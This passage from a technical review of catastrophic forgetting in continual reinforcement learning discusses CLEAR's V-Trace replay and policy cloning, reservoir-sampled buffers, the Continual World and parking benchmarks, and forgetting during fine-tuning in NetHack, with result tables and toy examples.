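$$\rho_k = \min\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}\right), \qquad c_i = \min\left(\bar c,\ \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}\right)$$

The last bracket in the sum is the prediction error at step $k$, which is the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the value the agent had expected. The product of the $c_i$ determines how much a later error changes the estimate for an earlier state.

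With both limits set to 1, the weights in the example become 1 for left and 0.2 for right. The value estimate $V$ stops changing when the weighted surprises cancel out:

$$0.5 \times 1 \times (1-V) + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (0-V) = 0$$

This gives $V = 0.83$, much closer to 0.9 than the uncorrected 0.5 but still too low. Espeholt and colleagues show that the result is the exact value of a policy between the old one and the current one, here one that goes left five times in six. The limit $\bar\rho$ determines which policy that is, while $\bar c$ affects only how fast the estimate converges. They tried 1, 10 and 100 for $\bar\rho$, and 1 worked best, so the benefit of lower variance outweighed the harm from bias.

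The policy update uses the same weight. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, in proportion to $\rho_t$, so replayed actions that the current policy would rarely take have little influence. For new experience, all the ratios are about 1 and V-Trace becomes an ordinary on-policy estimate, so CLEAR can use one algorithm for both the new and replayed halves of its data.

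Espeholt and colleagues designed V-Trace to correct for actors that lag a few updates behind the learner. They also tested it on five DeepMind Lab tasks, training on each task separately and drawing half of each batch from a replay buffer. Adding replay lowered the final score on all five tasks when they used no correction, but raised it on all five when they used V-Trace. In a game of laser tag, the agent with replay scored 2.8 without correction and 34.5 with V-Trace. Rolnick and colleagues found that V-Trace also works with the much older data in CLEAR's buffer.

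### Cloning the earlier policy

On replayed records only, CLEAR adds two further losses, which train the network to imitate its own past outputs:

$$L_{\text{policy-cloning}} = \sum_a \mu(a|s)\ln\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}, \qquad L_{\text{value-cloning}} = \left(V(s) - V_{\text{old}}(s)\right)^2$$

To make this possible, the buffer stores the old policy's probabilities for every action, along with its value estimate. The first loss is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, KL(old‖new). EWC's Fisher penalty approximates a similar quantity for small changes to the weights. CLEAR can compute the divergence directly because it keeps the old inputs.

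As in the corridor example, this direction of the divergence keeps the probability of every action the old policy used above zero. If the two policies were swapped in the divergence, the agent could drop one of those actions completely.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that cloning also makes the V-Trace updates less noisy, because it keeps the current policy close to the old ones and so keeps the importance ratios nearer to 1. They present this as an intuition that needs more formal study.

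Cloning can train the network to imitate a bad policy, because the earliest records come from an agent that had learned almost nothing. Rolnick and colleagues answer that better policies supply a growing share of the buffer as training continues. The cloning losses also have small weights, 0.01 for the policy and 0.005 for the value, compared with 1 for the main policy loss. In a state where the rewards clearly favor one action, the cloning losses should usually be too weak to make the agent choose another.

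### Separating forgetting from interference

Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the drop in performance after a task switch comes from forgetting or from interference. They used three DeepMind Lab tasks: finding objects, collecting things in rooms, and a puzzle with keys and doors. They trained a separate network on each task, one network on all three tasks at once, and another on one task at a time in a repeating cycle. Each task received the same total experience in all three setups.

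| Training | Finding objects | Collecting | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In turn, without CLEAR | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| In turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with a quarter of the data from the buffer | 30.28 | 7.83 | 17.86 |
| CLEAR with all of the data from the buffer | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |
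| CLEAR, buffer of 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| CLEAR, buffer of 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

The network trained on all three tasks at once did at least as well as the separate networks, so a single network could learn all three. Learning the tasks together helped slightly, perhaps because they all require the agent to process similar images and move around. When the same network trained on the tasks in turn, its scores were 38% to 45% below those of the separate networks. Since the tasks are compatible, that loss must come from forgetting.

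CLEAR recovered most of the lost performance. It scored above the separate network on finding objects and came within about 9% of it on the other two tasks. Rolnick and colleagues describe forgetting as "virtually eliminated", which fits their learning curves, where performance hardly dips when the task changes. In the table, though, CLEAR still scored 3% to 12% below training on all the tasks at once.

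These numbers are cumulative scores, meaning the average reward over the whole of training up to the end:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s<t} r_s$$

The cumulative scores reflect how fast the agent learns, how much it forgets between visits to a task and how quickly it recovers, rather than its final skill level. If an agent spends a third of its time on each of three tasks, and scores 20 on one of them while practicing it and 5 while training on the other two, its cumulative score on that task is about 10, although it never performs at that level. Rolnick and colleagues collected the scores by testing the agent on all three tasks throughout training, using extra copies that supplied no training data.

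The agents date from 2018, so their absolute scores are of historical interest, but the differences between the rows are still informative because the network and the tasks stayed the same. Each result is the mean of only three runs, so a difference as small as that between 18.13 and 18.21 is not meaningful.

### How much to replay

Most of CLEAR's benefit comes from replay with V-Trace. Without the cloning losses, the agent still achieved 79% to 93% of CLEAR's improvement over ordinary sequential training. Cloning supplied the rest and helped most with finding objects and with the puzzle.

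The proportion of old data made less difference than one might expect. The agent forgot little even when only a quarter of its training data came from the buffer. Training on replay alone, so that new experience affected the agent only after passing through the buffer, prevented forgetting very well, and scores on each task kept rising even while the actors were playing another one. But this agent learned the keys-and-doors puzzle slowly at first, and its cumulative score there was 26% below that of standard CLEAR.

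Rolnick and colleagues measured plasticity by inserting a fourth "probe" task at different points in the cycle. Standard CLEAR learned it equally well whether it came early or late. With 100% replay, the agent did markedly worse on the probe the later it came, because the probe then made up a smaller share of the buffer. If a new task arrives after nine earlier periods of equal length, it fills a tenth of a representative buffer by the end of its own period, and less before that. An agent that trained on the buffer alone would spend at least 90% of its updates during that period on other tasks, whereas an agent with a 50-50 mix of new and replayed experience would spend at least half on the new task.

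Meinert and colleagues call the probe test unusually direct evidence that a method can be stable and plastic at once, because most studies test only one of the two. They add that the tasks come from a small family and that the agent played ordinary episodes with resets.

### Keeping a fair sample in a bounded buffer

A replay buffer normally discards its oldest records when it is full. If one task lasts long enough, its records replace all the earlier ones, and replay no longer protects against forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this pattern in simulated parking, where one off-policy agent kept its earlier skills only while enough old samples remained in its buffer.

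CLEAR instead uses reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of all the experience so far without needing to know how much is coming. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, describes the classic version and credits it to Alan Waterman. A buffer with room for $n$ records stores the first $n$. After that, record number $t+1$ enters with probability $n/(t+1)$ and replaces a stored record chosen at random.

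This stays fair at every step. Suppose that each of the first $t$ records is in the buffer with probability $n/t$. When the next one arrives, a stored record loses its place with probability

$$\frac{n}{t+1}\times\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{t+1}$$

and survives with probability $t/(t+1)$. Its overall chance of being in the buffer is now

$$\frac{n}{t}\times\frac{t}{t+1} = \frac{n}{t+1}$$

which is the same as the newcomer's. A frame from the first minute is as likely to be there as one from the last.

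CLEAR uses an equivalent method from *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018). It assigns each stretch of play a random number and keeps the stretches with the highest numbers in the buffer. The method does not require the agent to know which task it is on.

Rolnick and colleagues compared buffers of 450 million, 50 million and 5 million frames over a run of 900 million frames. The smallest buffer held one frame in 180, yet it led to cumulative scores almost as good as those from the larger ones. Its learning curves showed some forgetting, possibly because the network trained so often on the same few examples that it overfitted to them.

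Isele and Cosgun compared four rules for choosing which experiences to keep, using a simulated car that learned to cross five kinds of road intersection, one after another. Random sampling prevented forgetting, as did a rule that spread the stored experiences across as many different situations as possible. Keeping the most surprising experiences failed to prevent forgetting, and so did keeping those with the highest returns. Isele and Cosgun attribute the failure of the surprise rule to its selecting experiences the network has not yet learned, rather than those it should retain.

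Random sampling stores experiences in proportion to the time spent on each task, so it keeps few from a task that is brief but important. Isele and Cosgun trained the car on 2,000 experiences of turning right and then 25,000 of crossing a six-lane road. Right turns would make up only about 7% of a random sample, and the car forgot less about turning right under the rule that favored variety.

Later, *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) combined both kinds of buffer, giving half the space to recent experience and half to a reservoir. Its agent learns a model that predicts what will happen in a game, and trains its policy on play that the model simulates. On six Atari games in sequence, it forgot nearly twenty times less than DreamerV3, a similar agent that used the same total space for recent experience only. DreamerV3 learned new games faster, so the protection against forgetting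 came with some loss of plasticity. Changing the reservoir's share to a quarter or three quarters made a modest difference, about as large as the variation between runs.

The whole ARROW buffer held about 524,000 observations, roughly a tenth as many as CLEAR's smallest buffer. Alyahya and colleagues left CLEAR out of their comparison because its published tests all used much larger buffers, so those tests don't show how well CLEAR would work with so little memory.

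### CLEAR, EWC and Progress & Compress on Atari

Rolnick and colleagues also compared CLEAR with the methods that protect weights. They used the same six Atari games, playing time and network as Schwarz and colleagues used for Progress & Compress, and set CLEAR's share of replay to 25%. The cumulative scores are in the paper's 2019 conference version.

| Game | Plain training | EWC | Progress & Compress | CLEAR |
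|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 346 | 549 | 455 | 427 |
| Krull | 5,512 | 5,353 | 7,025 | 8,845 |
| Beam Rider | 953 | 433 | 743 | 585 |
| Hero | 2,737 | 4,499 | 3,433 | 8,106 |
| Star Gunner | 1,065 | 704 | 1,262 | 992 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 754 | 640 | 925 | 1,223 |

CLEAR had the best score on three games and beat EWC on five. It beat Progress & Compress on three games and lost to it on three, but its wins were by larger margins, especially on Hero. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that CLEAR did significantly better than EWC and slightly better than Progress & Compress, though the second claim is generous given the even split.

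Plain training also beat EWC on four of the six games, despite severe forgetting. Agents trained this way relearned each game quickly when it returned, which helped their cumulative scores. Agents trained with EWC forgot less but learned new games slowly. Cumulative score overstates the value of plain training if an agent has to perform well as soon as an old task returns, as a robot might.

The methods also had different advantages, since EWC and Progress & Compress used information about when the game changed, while CLEAR instead used a large store of old experience. Rolnick and colleagues accept that protecting the weights may be better where storing experience is impossible, and suggest that the two approaches could be combined.

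### Storage, privacy and outdated rewards

For each step, CLEAR's buffer holds the image, the action, the reward, the old policy's outputs and its value estimate. If each step takes up 10 kilobytes, 450 million steps take up 4.5 terabytes and 5 million take up 50 gigabytes. A data center can store this much data, but a small robot may not be able to.

Privacy could be a harder limit. A household robot's buffer would contain pictures of somebody's home, and an assistant's would contain private conversations. Reservoir sampling doesn't remove records because of their age, so a few from the first day may stay in the buffer for as long as the agent keeps learning. Deleting them at the owner's request would stop further training on them but would not undo their effect on the weights.

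In generative replay, a second network learns to imitate past experience and the agent trains on the imitations, so the original records don't have to be kept. Pan and colleagues describe a version for the strategy game StarCraft II that retains only minimal information about each past task. Meinert and colleagues point out that generative replay saves storage but requires extra weights and computation. It may not solve the privacy problem either, since the generator is meant to reproduce what it has seen. An agent that can revisit old tasks at will can store just their starting points. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer old questions again, which worked much better than replaying its earlier answers.

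CLEAR also has no protection against outdated rewards, the problem illustrated by the corridor robot's shelf records. V-Trace corrects for a change in the policy, but it takes the reward $r_k$ straight from the record. Suppose that in the two-action example, the right action now earns the reward that the left action used to earn. From the old records, V-Trace would estimate fairly accurately how well the current policy would have done under the old reward. The cloning losses would pull the agent back toward the policy that suited that old reward.

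Reservoir sampling prolongs the problem. Once the agent has trained on the new goal for as long as it did on the old one, outdated records still make up half of the buffer, or a quarter of all training data in a 50-50 mix. They fall to a tenth of the buffer only after the agent has trained on the new goal for nine times as long as on the old one. An ordinary buffer would discard them all by the time it refilled.

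Rolnick and colleagues did not test a change of this kind. They acknowledge that their method, like any other that prevents forgetting, would fail in some situations, such as when the available actions change, and that agents may need ways to forget selectively. Meinert and colleagues make the same criticism of the buffer, which has no mechanism for identifying obsolete experience.

One partial remedy, which Alyahya and colleagues mention, is a buffer by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2023). It discards stored samples close to newly observed states instead of the oldest ones. In the corridor, a robot that found no reward at the shelf would gradually replace its old records of that end and keep the rest. This works if the old goal never returns. If the owner alternates between shelf and dock, the robot would lose records that it will need again. Keeping both sets of records, however, would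 train a single policy toward opposite actions in the same cell.

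## Sequences of control tasks for robot arms and parking cars

Replay prevented most forgetting in DeepMind Lab. It did much worse in *Continual World*, a 2021 benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, where an agent that kept all its past experience finished with an average success rate of 12%, compared with 80% for the best method. However, a 2026 study of simulated parking found replay helpful. Both studies trained small agents from scratch, and their replay agents used the same learning algorithm.

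### Ten tasks for one robot arm

Maciej Wołczyk, Michał Zając and colleagues built the benchmark from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated arm. They chose ten that an untrained agent could learn within a million steps, but not too easily. In order, the arm has to use a hammer, push an object past a wall, close a faucet, push an object back, pull with a stick, press a handle from the side, push an object, place one on a shelf, close a window and unplug a peg. They named this sequence CW10. CW20 runs through it twice and takes 20 million steps.

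At each step the agent receives 12 numbers, which give the positions of the gripper, one or two objects and the goal. It responds with four numbers that move the arm and open or close the gripper. Each task has its own reward function, which gives credit for partial progress during training. In tests, an attempt succeeds only if the object ends up close enough to its goal.

The 12 numbers are not enough to determine which task the arm faces, so a policy that relied on them alone could suffer from interference between tasks. The network therefore has a separate output layer, or "head", for each task, and the experimenter selects the right one.

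The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), a common off-policy method. It trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return of each action in each state. The critic learns from records in a replay buffer, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. In the standard setup, the buffer starts empty after every task switch, and the arm moves at random for 10,000 steps to collect new data.

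The table compares eight methods. Forgetting is the success rate on a task just after training on it minus the rate at the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks.

| Method | Protection for old tasks | Final success, CW10 | Final success, CW20 | Forgetting, CW20 | Forward transfer, CW20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | None | 10% | 5% | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| L2 | Equal penalty on changes to all weights | 48% | 43% | 0.02 | −0.71 |
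| EWC | Penalty weighted by Fisher information | 66% | 60% | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| MAS | Penalty weighted by each weight's effect on the output | 59% | 51% | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| VCL | Penalty on changes to a probability distribution over the weights | 53% | 48% | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| PackNet | Frozen weights for each finished task | 83% | 80% | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| A-GEM | Correction of updates that conflict with stored examples | 13% | 7% | 0.71 | 0.13 |
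| Perfect Memory | All past experience stays in the buffer | 29% | 12% | 0.07 | −1.34 |

PackNet, the most successful method, keeps the weights that matter most for each task (5% of the network in CW20). It retrains them briefly on data it already has, then freezes them and leaves the rest of the network free for later tasks. It has to know the number of tasks in advance to divide up the weights.

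Forward transfer is how much an agent's average success during training exceeds that of a fresh agent, divided by the largest possible gain. It cannot exceed 1, but it has no fixed minimum. An agent that never succeeds scores −0.25 on a task where a fresh agent averages 0.2, and −3 where a fresh agent averages 0.75. Failures on tasks that a fresh agent learns quickly therefore dominate the average. Perfect Memory scored −2.92 on pushing and only −0.24 on placing an object on a shelf, although it made essentially no progress on either.

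### Remembering old tasks without learning new ones

Adding forgetting to final success gives the average success rate just after training on each task. On CW20 it was 78% for sequential fine-tuning, 62% for EWC, 45% for L2 and 19% for Perfect Memory. Sequential fine-tuning learned most tasks well and then forgot all but the last one. EWC and L2 learned less but kept nearly all of it. Perfect Memory also forgot little, mainly because it had learned little.

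Wołczyk and colleagues argue in *Continual World* that researchers had focused too much on forgetting because competing aims are hard to balance. Many methods prevent forgetting by restricting what the network can learn next, so they look like a solution when tested only on forgetting. On forgetting alone, L2 does almost as well as PackNet.

They also argue that agents need memory to learn new tasks faster, as well as to repeat old ones. To test this, they put together eight sequences of three tasks in which the first task was more useful than the second for learning the third. Training on the first task and then directly on the third gave an average forward transfer of 0.57. With the second task in between, this fell to 0.40 for sequential fine-tuning, which forgot old tasks, and fell further for the two methods designed to preserve old knowledge, to 0.19 for PackNet and 0.08 for EWC.

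CW20 gave a similar result. For reference, Wołczyk and colleagues took the best transfer to each task from any single earlier task. This averaged 0.46, and no method came close. Transfer was lower in the second half of the sequence than in the first, even though every task in the second half was a repeat, which should have made transfer easy. With EWC, it fell on all ten tasks, although the agent had forgotten almost none of them.

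Part of the shortfall, which looks like a failure to use old knowledge, came from starting each task with unfamiliar random data. An agent that had just learned to push and then started the same task again with an empty buffer and a period of random movement learned no faster than a fresh agent. Keeping the old buffer raised its forward transfer on that task from −0.03 to 0.64. Across all ten tasks, transfer from a task to itself was 0.38 with the original setup, 0.58 with the buffer kept, and 0.61 with the random movement skipped.

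High transfer is also of limited use by itself, since sequential fine-tuning had the best transfer in the table and the worst final success rate. The results support measuring both but don't show that forgetting was a minor problem.

### Which parts of the agent carry transfer

In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks to find out what carries over from one task to the next. They kept selected parts of the agent for the second task and reset the rest. "Exploration" in the table means that the agent used its old policy for the first 10,000 steps of the second task instead of moving randomly.

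| Carried over to the second task | Forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Exploration | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Actor, critic and exploration | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |
| Critic, with all but its output layer frozen | −1.29 | 0 | 100 |
| Old replay buffer | −0.82 | 4 | 88 |

The benefits of the three parts were additive. The critic contributed most, which is surprising because it only helps with training and is not used to choose actions afterwards.

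The critic's old weights were a useful starting point only if training could change them. Freezing everything except the output layer made learning almost impossible. Freezing just the first two of the critic's four hidden layers gave a transfer of −0.36, while freezing the last two gave 0.07. In image recognition, by contrast, networks often reuse early layers unchanged.

Protecting the critic against forgetting was also harmful. On CW10, EWC reached 66% when it protected only the actor. Adding a tiny penalty on changes to the critic left the result about the same, but a stronger one cut it to 27%. For this reason, all the protective methods in the first table except A-GEM and Perfect Memory left the critic free to change. An agent can perform old tasks without an accurate critic, but it may have to retrain the critic to improve at them.

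Wołczyk and colleagues combined these findings in a method called ClonEx-SAC. It stores 10,000 observations from each finished task, labels them with the finished policy's action probabilities and trains the actor to keep reproducing them. CLEAR's cloning loss is similar but minimizes KL(old‖new), while ClonEx-SAC minimizes KL(new‖old). When a new task starts, ClonEx-SAC tries all its old policies and uses the one with the highest return to collect the first data.

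On CW20, ClonEx-SAC reached 87% success and a forward transfer of 0.54, compared with 80% and 0.18 for PackNet. The reference value for transfer, recalculated to allow for better exploration, was 0.55. On CW10, ClonEx-SAC led PackNet by only 86% to 84%, which is within the uncertainty of the runs. Choosing among old policies raised transfer from 0.36 to 0.54 on CW20 but only from 0.41 to 0.44 on CW10. Much of the gain on CW20 probably came from the repeated tasks, for which the agent already had a working policy.

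### Four parking angles

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kim Nolle, Ivana Dusparic and colleagues asked whether some kinds of learning algorithm forget less than others even without added methods to prevent forgetting. They trained a simulated car to park in spaces at four angles: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. The car trained for 500,000 steps on each angle. An episode ended when the car parked, crashed or ran out of time.

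Nolle and colleagues compared the on-policy algorithm PPO, which keeps no old data, with SAC, whose buffer held the latest million steps, and Drama, which learns a model of the environment and trains a PPO agent on experience that the model simulates. They tuned the settings and the reward function for perpendicular parking only, as a developer who does not know the future tasks would have to.

PPO and Drama lost most of their ability at perpendicular parking soon after the switch to the 25° spaces. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. By then, half of the perpendicular records had left the replay buffer, and the rest made up a quarter of its contents. The last of them were gone by step 1.5 million. This timing supports the explanation that SAC retained the skill because it was still training on it.

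PPO's backward transfer over the sequence was −0.904. Perfect parking scores 1, so the agent had lost nearly everything it had learned about the first three angles. When Nolle and colleagues trained on all four angles in random alternation, each algorithm did about as well as when it trained on each angle alone. As in DeepMind Lab, the losses in the sequence therefore came from forgetting rather than interference.

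Adding EWC to PPO improved backward transfer only to −0.764 at best, whereas in Continual World EWC had almost eliminated forgetting. The separate heads in Continual World probably made forgetting easier to prevent. Nolle and colleagues also tried penalty strengths $\lambda$ only from 0.5 to 10, while Wołczyk and colleagues tried values up to 100,000 and chose 10,000. These numbers are not directly comparable because the scales of the two losses may differ, but Nolle and colleagues may have missed a better setting for EWC in the parking study.

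### A different order and a misleading reward

Nolle and colleagues also ran the parking tasks in reverse, starting with parallel parking. PPO and Drama again forgot after each switch, and SAC again retained earlier tasks for as long as its buffer allowed. But all three agents learned the diagonal and perpendicular tasks less well than in the original order or when trained on one angle alone. Learning parallel parking first seems to have made later learning harder, which would be a loss of plasticity.

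Parallel parking was difficult for all three algorithms even when they trained only on that task. PPO's success rate leveled off at around 60% after a million steps. The reward depended on how closely the car's position and heading matched a target, so a car parked just as well but facing the opposite way received a low reward and had to turn around to earn the full one.

With the reward changed to accept either direction, the car at first learned to stop beside the space. It parked reliably only after further tuning, which included a larger store of experience and larger training batches. The original reward function had worked for perpendicular and diagonal spaces, and its flaw became serious only when the task changed.

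Task order also affects performance on the robot arm. Over 20 random orderings of the ten tasks, the final success rate averaged 72% for PackNet and 53% for EWC, compared with 83% and 66% in the standard order, though the ranking of the main methods stayed the same. The positive transfer in Continual World does not extend to all robot-arm tasks. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sequential fine-tuning on another series of Meta-World tasks had a forward transfer of −0.294, meaning that earlier training made new tasks harder to learn.

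The parking results come from five runs each for PPO and SAC and three for Drama, with only one algorithm of each type. PPO and SAC also differ in more than their use of old data, so the comparison alone can't prove that replay made the difference. In Continual World, the sequential fine-tuning agent also used SAC, but its buffer was emptied after each task switch, and it forgot nearly everything. Off-policy learning evidently doesn't protect an agent unless it still has old data to learn from. The ranking also applies to small agents trained from scratch, whereas in pretrained language models, on-policy training often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

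### Does task similarity predict the damage?

A PPO agent forgot the parking tasks almost completely when it learned them in sequence, even though they differ only in the angle of the space. Nolle and colleagues had expected an agent to learn the sequence without difficulty, but an agent can evidently still forget tasks that look similar to people.

In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, posted online in August 2026, Graham (2023) tested the effect of similarity more directly. An agent learned to cross a network of connected points from west to east in as few steps as possible. It then trained on an altered version and returned to the original. Graham varied the size of the alteration, used networks of three levels of complexity and ran 100 trials. Graham measured forgetting as the difference between the steps the agent needed on the original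 network before and after the extra training.

Similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own. In the two simpler kinds of network, average forgetting was high for both very similar and very different tasks, and lower in between. Earlier studies of supervised learning, which Graham reviews, had instead found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. But few of Graham's networks were at either extreme of similarity, and a handful of agents that wandered for thousands of steps could raise an average considerably.

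The design also limits what the result can show. Forgetting was measured as an absolute difference, so an agent that improved on the original network would count as having forgotten. The similarity score used distances and areas, but the agent responded only to how the points were connected. The agent stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each action in each state, so training on one entry could not change another through shared weights, as it can in a neural network.

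The earlier two-weight example suggests why a single score for task similarity may never be enough. Such a score mixes the overlap between inputs with the agreement between answers. In the example, the inputs of tasks A and B overlapped by the same amount whatever B's target was, but the target determined whether training on B damaged A.

Continual World similarly found that transfer, the benefit of earlier training, depended more on the second task than on the first. Almost any earlier task helped with pushing an object back, but almost none helped with ordinary pushing.

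### Why full replay failed in one setting

The critic is probably the main cause of Perfect Memory's failure. In the two-task experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues, training the actor to imitate its old outputs on stored observations had no effect on transfer. Also training the critic to imitate its old outputs lowered transfer to −0.56. The new task's data were the same in both cases, so the critic's old targets must have caused the drop.

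The critic may be sensitive because its training targets include its own estimates for later states, so an error can spread from state to state. The actor then learns from these errors. Perfect Memory cannot avoid this problem because it trains both networks on all the old records.

A second likely cause is the small share of new data. By the end of the twentieth task, that task makes up only 5% of a buffer that holds everything, or about six records in a standard batch of 128. Perfect Memory did no better than sequential fine-tuning with that batch size, but its final success rate rose to between 10% and 15% with batches of 512. CLEAR avoided this problem by taking half of its training data from new experience.

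But dilution cannot be the whole explanation. Keeping the old buffer harmed learning in 88 of the 100 task pairs, even though the new task fills half of the buffer by the end of its training period.

The parking agent's replay buffer held only a million steps, the equivalent of two tasks, so from the second task onward the current task filled half of it by the end of each period. The four parking tasks also shared one reward function, while the ten arm tasks each had their own, which could give the critic targets of very different sizes. When Wołczyk and colleagues trained on all ten arm tasks at once, the success rate was only 51%, and it rose to 65% when they rescaled the rewards. In parking, training on a mix of the tasks worked about as well as training on each one separately.

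These differences fit the results, but neither study varied them one at a time. An experiment on the arm tasks with rescaled rewards and a fixed 50% share of new data would be more informative. There is some evidence that SAC can use replay across tasks. Meinert and colleagues describe 3RL, a method by Caccia and colleagues that combines SAC with a network that remembers recent events. 3RL keeps separate buffers for the current task and old tasks, and gives priority to the current one. This replay reduces forgetting.

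### Are such sequences too tidy?

Meinert and colleagues object that experiments of this kind leave out much of what makes continual learning difficult. An agent in long-term use would receive no signal when its task changes and no label for the current one. An agent can use the label to choose how to act and the signal to decide when to store what it has learned. Continual World supplies both. The parking agents received neither while they learned, except that EWC needed to know when a task had ended.

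Both studies divide experience into short episodes and reset the scene after each one. An arm that knocks an object out of reach can reach it again in the next episode, and a car that crashes reappears undamaged. Resets let an agent practice the same situations many times but also undo the consequences of its mistakes. Meinert and colleagues want agents to learn continuously, without resets, so that actions can have lasting effects.

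Their third objection is to tuning over the whole lifetime. Wołczyk and colleagues chose the settings for each method that gave the best average performance at the end of the sequence. An agent with only one lifetime could not do this, because the choice depends on tasks it has not yet met. The parking study did not tune this way, and its agents failed at parallel parking, a weakness that tuning on all four angles might have hidden.

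*Continual World* acknowledges many of these limits, including its dependence on SAC, known task boundaries and lack of gradual change. Wołczyk and colleagues also tested a version with a single head and the task number as an extra input. Forgetting under EWC rose from 0.03 to 0.14, so the separate heads had provided some of the protection against forgetting. Among later papers that adapt the benchmark, *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) keeps its tasks and their order, while *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) replaces trial and error with 2,500 demonstrations per task from a scripted expert. Success rates from training on demonstrations are weak evidence of how well a reinforcement learning agent would cope.

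Meinert and colleagues accept that the simplifications make controlled study practical. Resets and known task boundaries let an experimenter train the same agent on one task, on a mixture and on a sequence, and so distinguish forgetting from interference and from an inability to learn. They also let the experimenter carry over the critic but not the actor, or empty the buffer and change nothing else. The 2022 study of transfer, including its preparation, took more than 100,000 training runs, which would hardly be possible if each agent learned in one long run that could not be repeated.

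Experimenters can drop some of the conveniences without losing that control. Meinert and colleagues cite an experiment by Anand and Precup in which an agent learned in one continuous run while its rewards changed on a schedule it was not given. The experimenters knew the schedule, so they could measure how each change affected the agent.

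## Forgetting pretrained skills within NetHack

The Atari, parking and robot-arm experiments all moved an agent from one task to another. An agent can also forget while training on a single, unchanging task, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They took pretrained agents, which had already learned part of a task or how to imitate an expert at it, and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, with reinforcement learning. In the video game NetHack, plain fine-tuning cut the average score from about 5,200 points to about 650. Fine-tuning with a method to reduce forgetting raised the average score to over 10,000, a record for neural networks at the time.

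Only the final task counted in these experiments. Forgetting did harm because the final task needed the old skills.

### Losing a skill before reaching the place to use it

Suppose an agent can play the late levels of a game but not the early ones. Every episode starts at the beginning, where the agent soon fails, so nearly all of its new training data come from the early levels. It then gets worse at the late levels because it rarely practices them, just as the corridor robot's behavior gets worse in the cell it rarely enters. By the time the agent can get through the early levels, it has forgotten how to play the late ones and has to learn them again.

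Wołczyk and colleagues describe two forms of the problem. In a "state coverage gap", pretraining covered only the late states. Their example is a robot that can pick up and place objects but must first open a drawer. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the agent learned to imitate an expert at the whole task, but small errors keep it from getting far. An imitator with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step survives 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time, so it rarely reaches the late states, even if it would play them well.

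### A walk to an apple and back

Their simplest demonstration is a walk along a line. The agent starts at home, walks right to an apple and then walks back left. A step in the correct direction earns 1, a step the other way earns −1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent observes one number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $c$ on the way back. It has two weights, $w$ and $b$, and steps right with probability

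$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\,o+b)}}$$

With $c = 0.1$ and initial weights of zero, the agent pretrains only on the way back until it steps left 95% of the time. Each update changes $b$ ten times as much as $w$, so the agent mostly learns to step left whatever it observes. Fine-tuning then starts from home. The table shows the results when all the new data come from the way out.

| Steps right on the way out | Weights $(w, b)$ | Steps left on the way back |
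|---|---|---|
| 5%, before fine-tuning | (−0.30, −2.97) | 95% |
| 25% | (−0.48, −1.15) | 77% |
| 50% | (−0.59, −0.06) | 53% |
| 65% | (−0.65, 0.55) | 38% |

If the apple is 30 steps away, an agent that steps right half the time reaches it in about 1 episode in 100 at most. An agent that steps right 65% of the time reaches it in roughly half of its episodes, usually with few steps left. By then it would more often walk the wrong way on the return trip, although it has had almost no experience of that trip since pretraining. With the weights (−30, 0), the agent would step in the correct direction 95% of the time on both trips, so a single policy could do both. The agent loses the old skill because $b$ shifts its output the same way on both trips. Wołczyk and colleagues call this interference, a term they don't limit to tasks that no single policy can solve.

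The damage depends on how different the two observations are. At $c = 1$, training on the way out would not affect the way back. In experiments, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when $c$ was smaller and when the apple was farther away.

An agent may also never recover the lost skill. In another of their examples, a single weight $\theta$ controls behavior in two states. The agent moves from the first state to the second with probability $\theta$ and stays in the second with probability $2|\theta - 0.5|$, where staying earns a reward and leaving loses one. Pretraining on the second state alone gives $\theta = 0$, so the agent always stays in that state but never reaches it from the first. At $\theta = 1$ it would always move to the second state and stay there, for a return of 10. But as $\theta$ rises from 0, the agent also starts leaving the second state, and fine-tuning gets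 stuck at $\theta = 0.11$, with a return of 2.22.

### Four ways to keep the old skills

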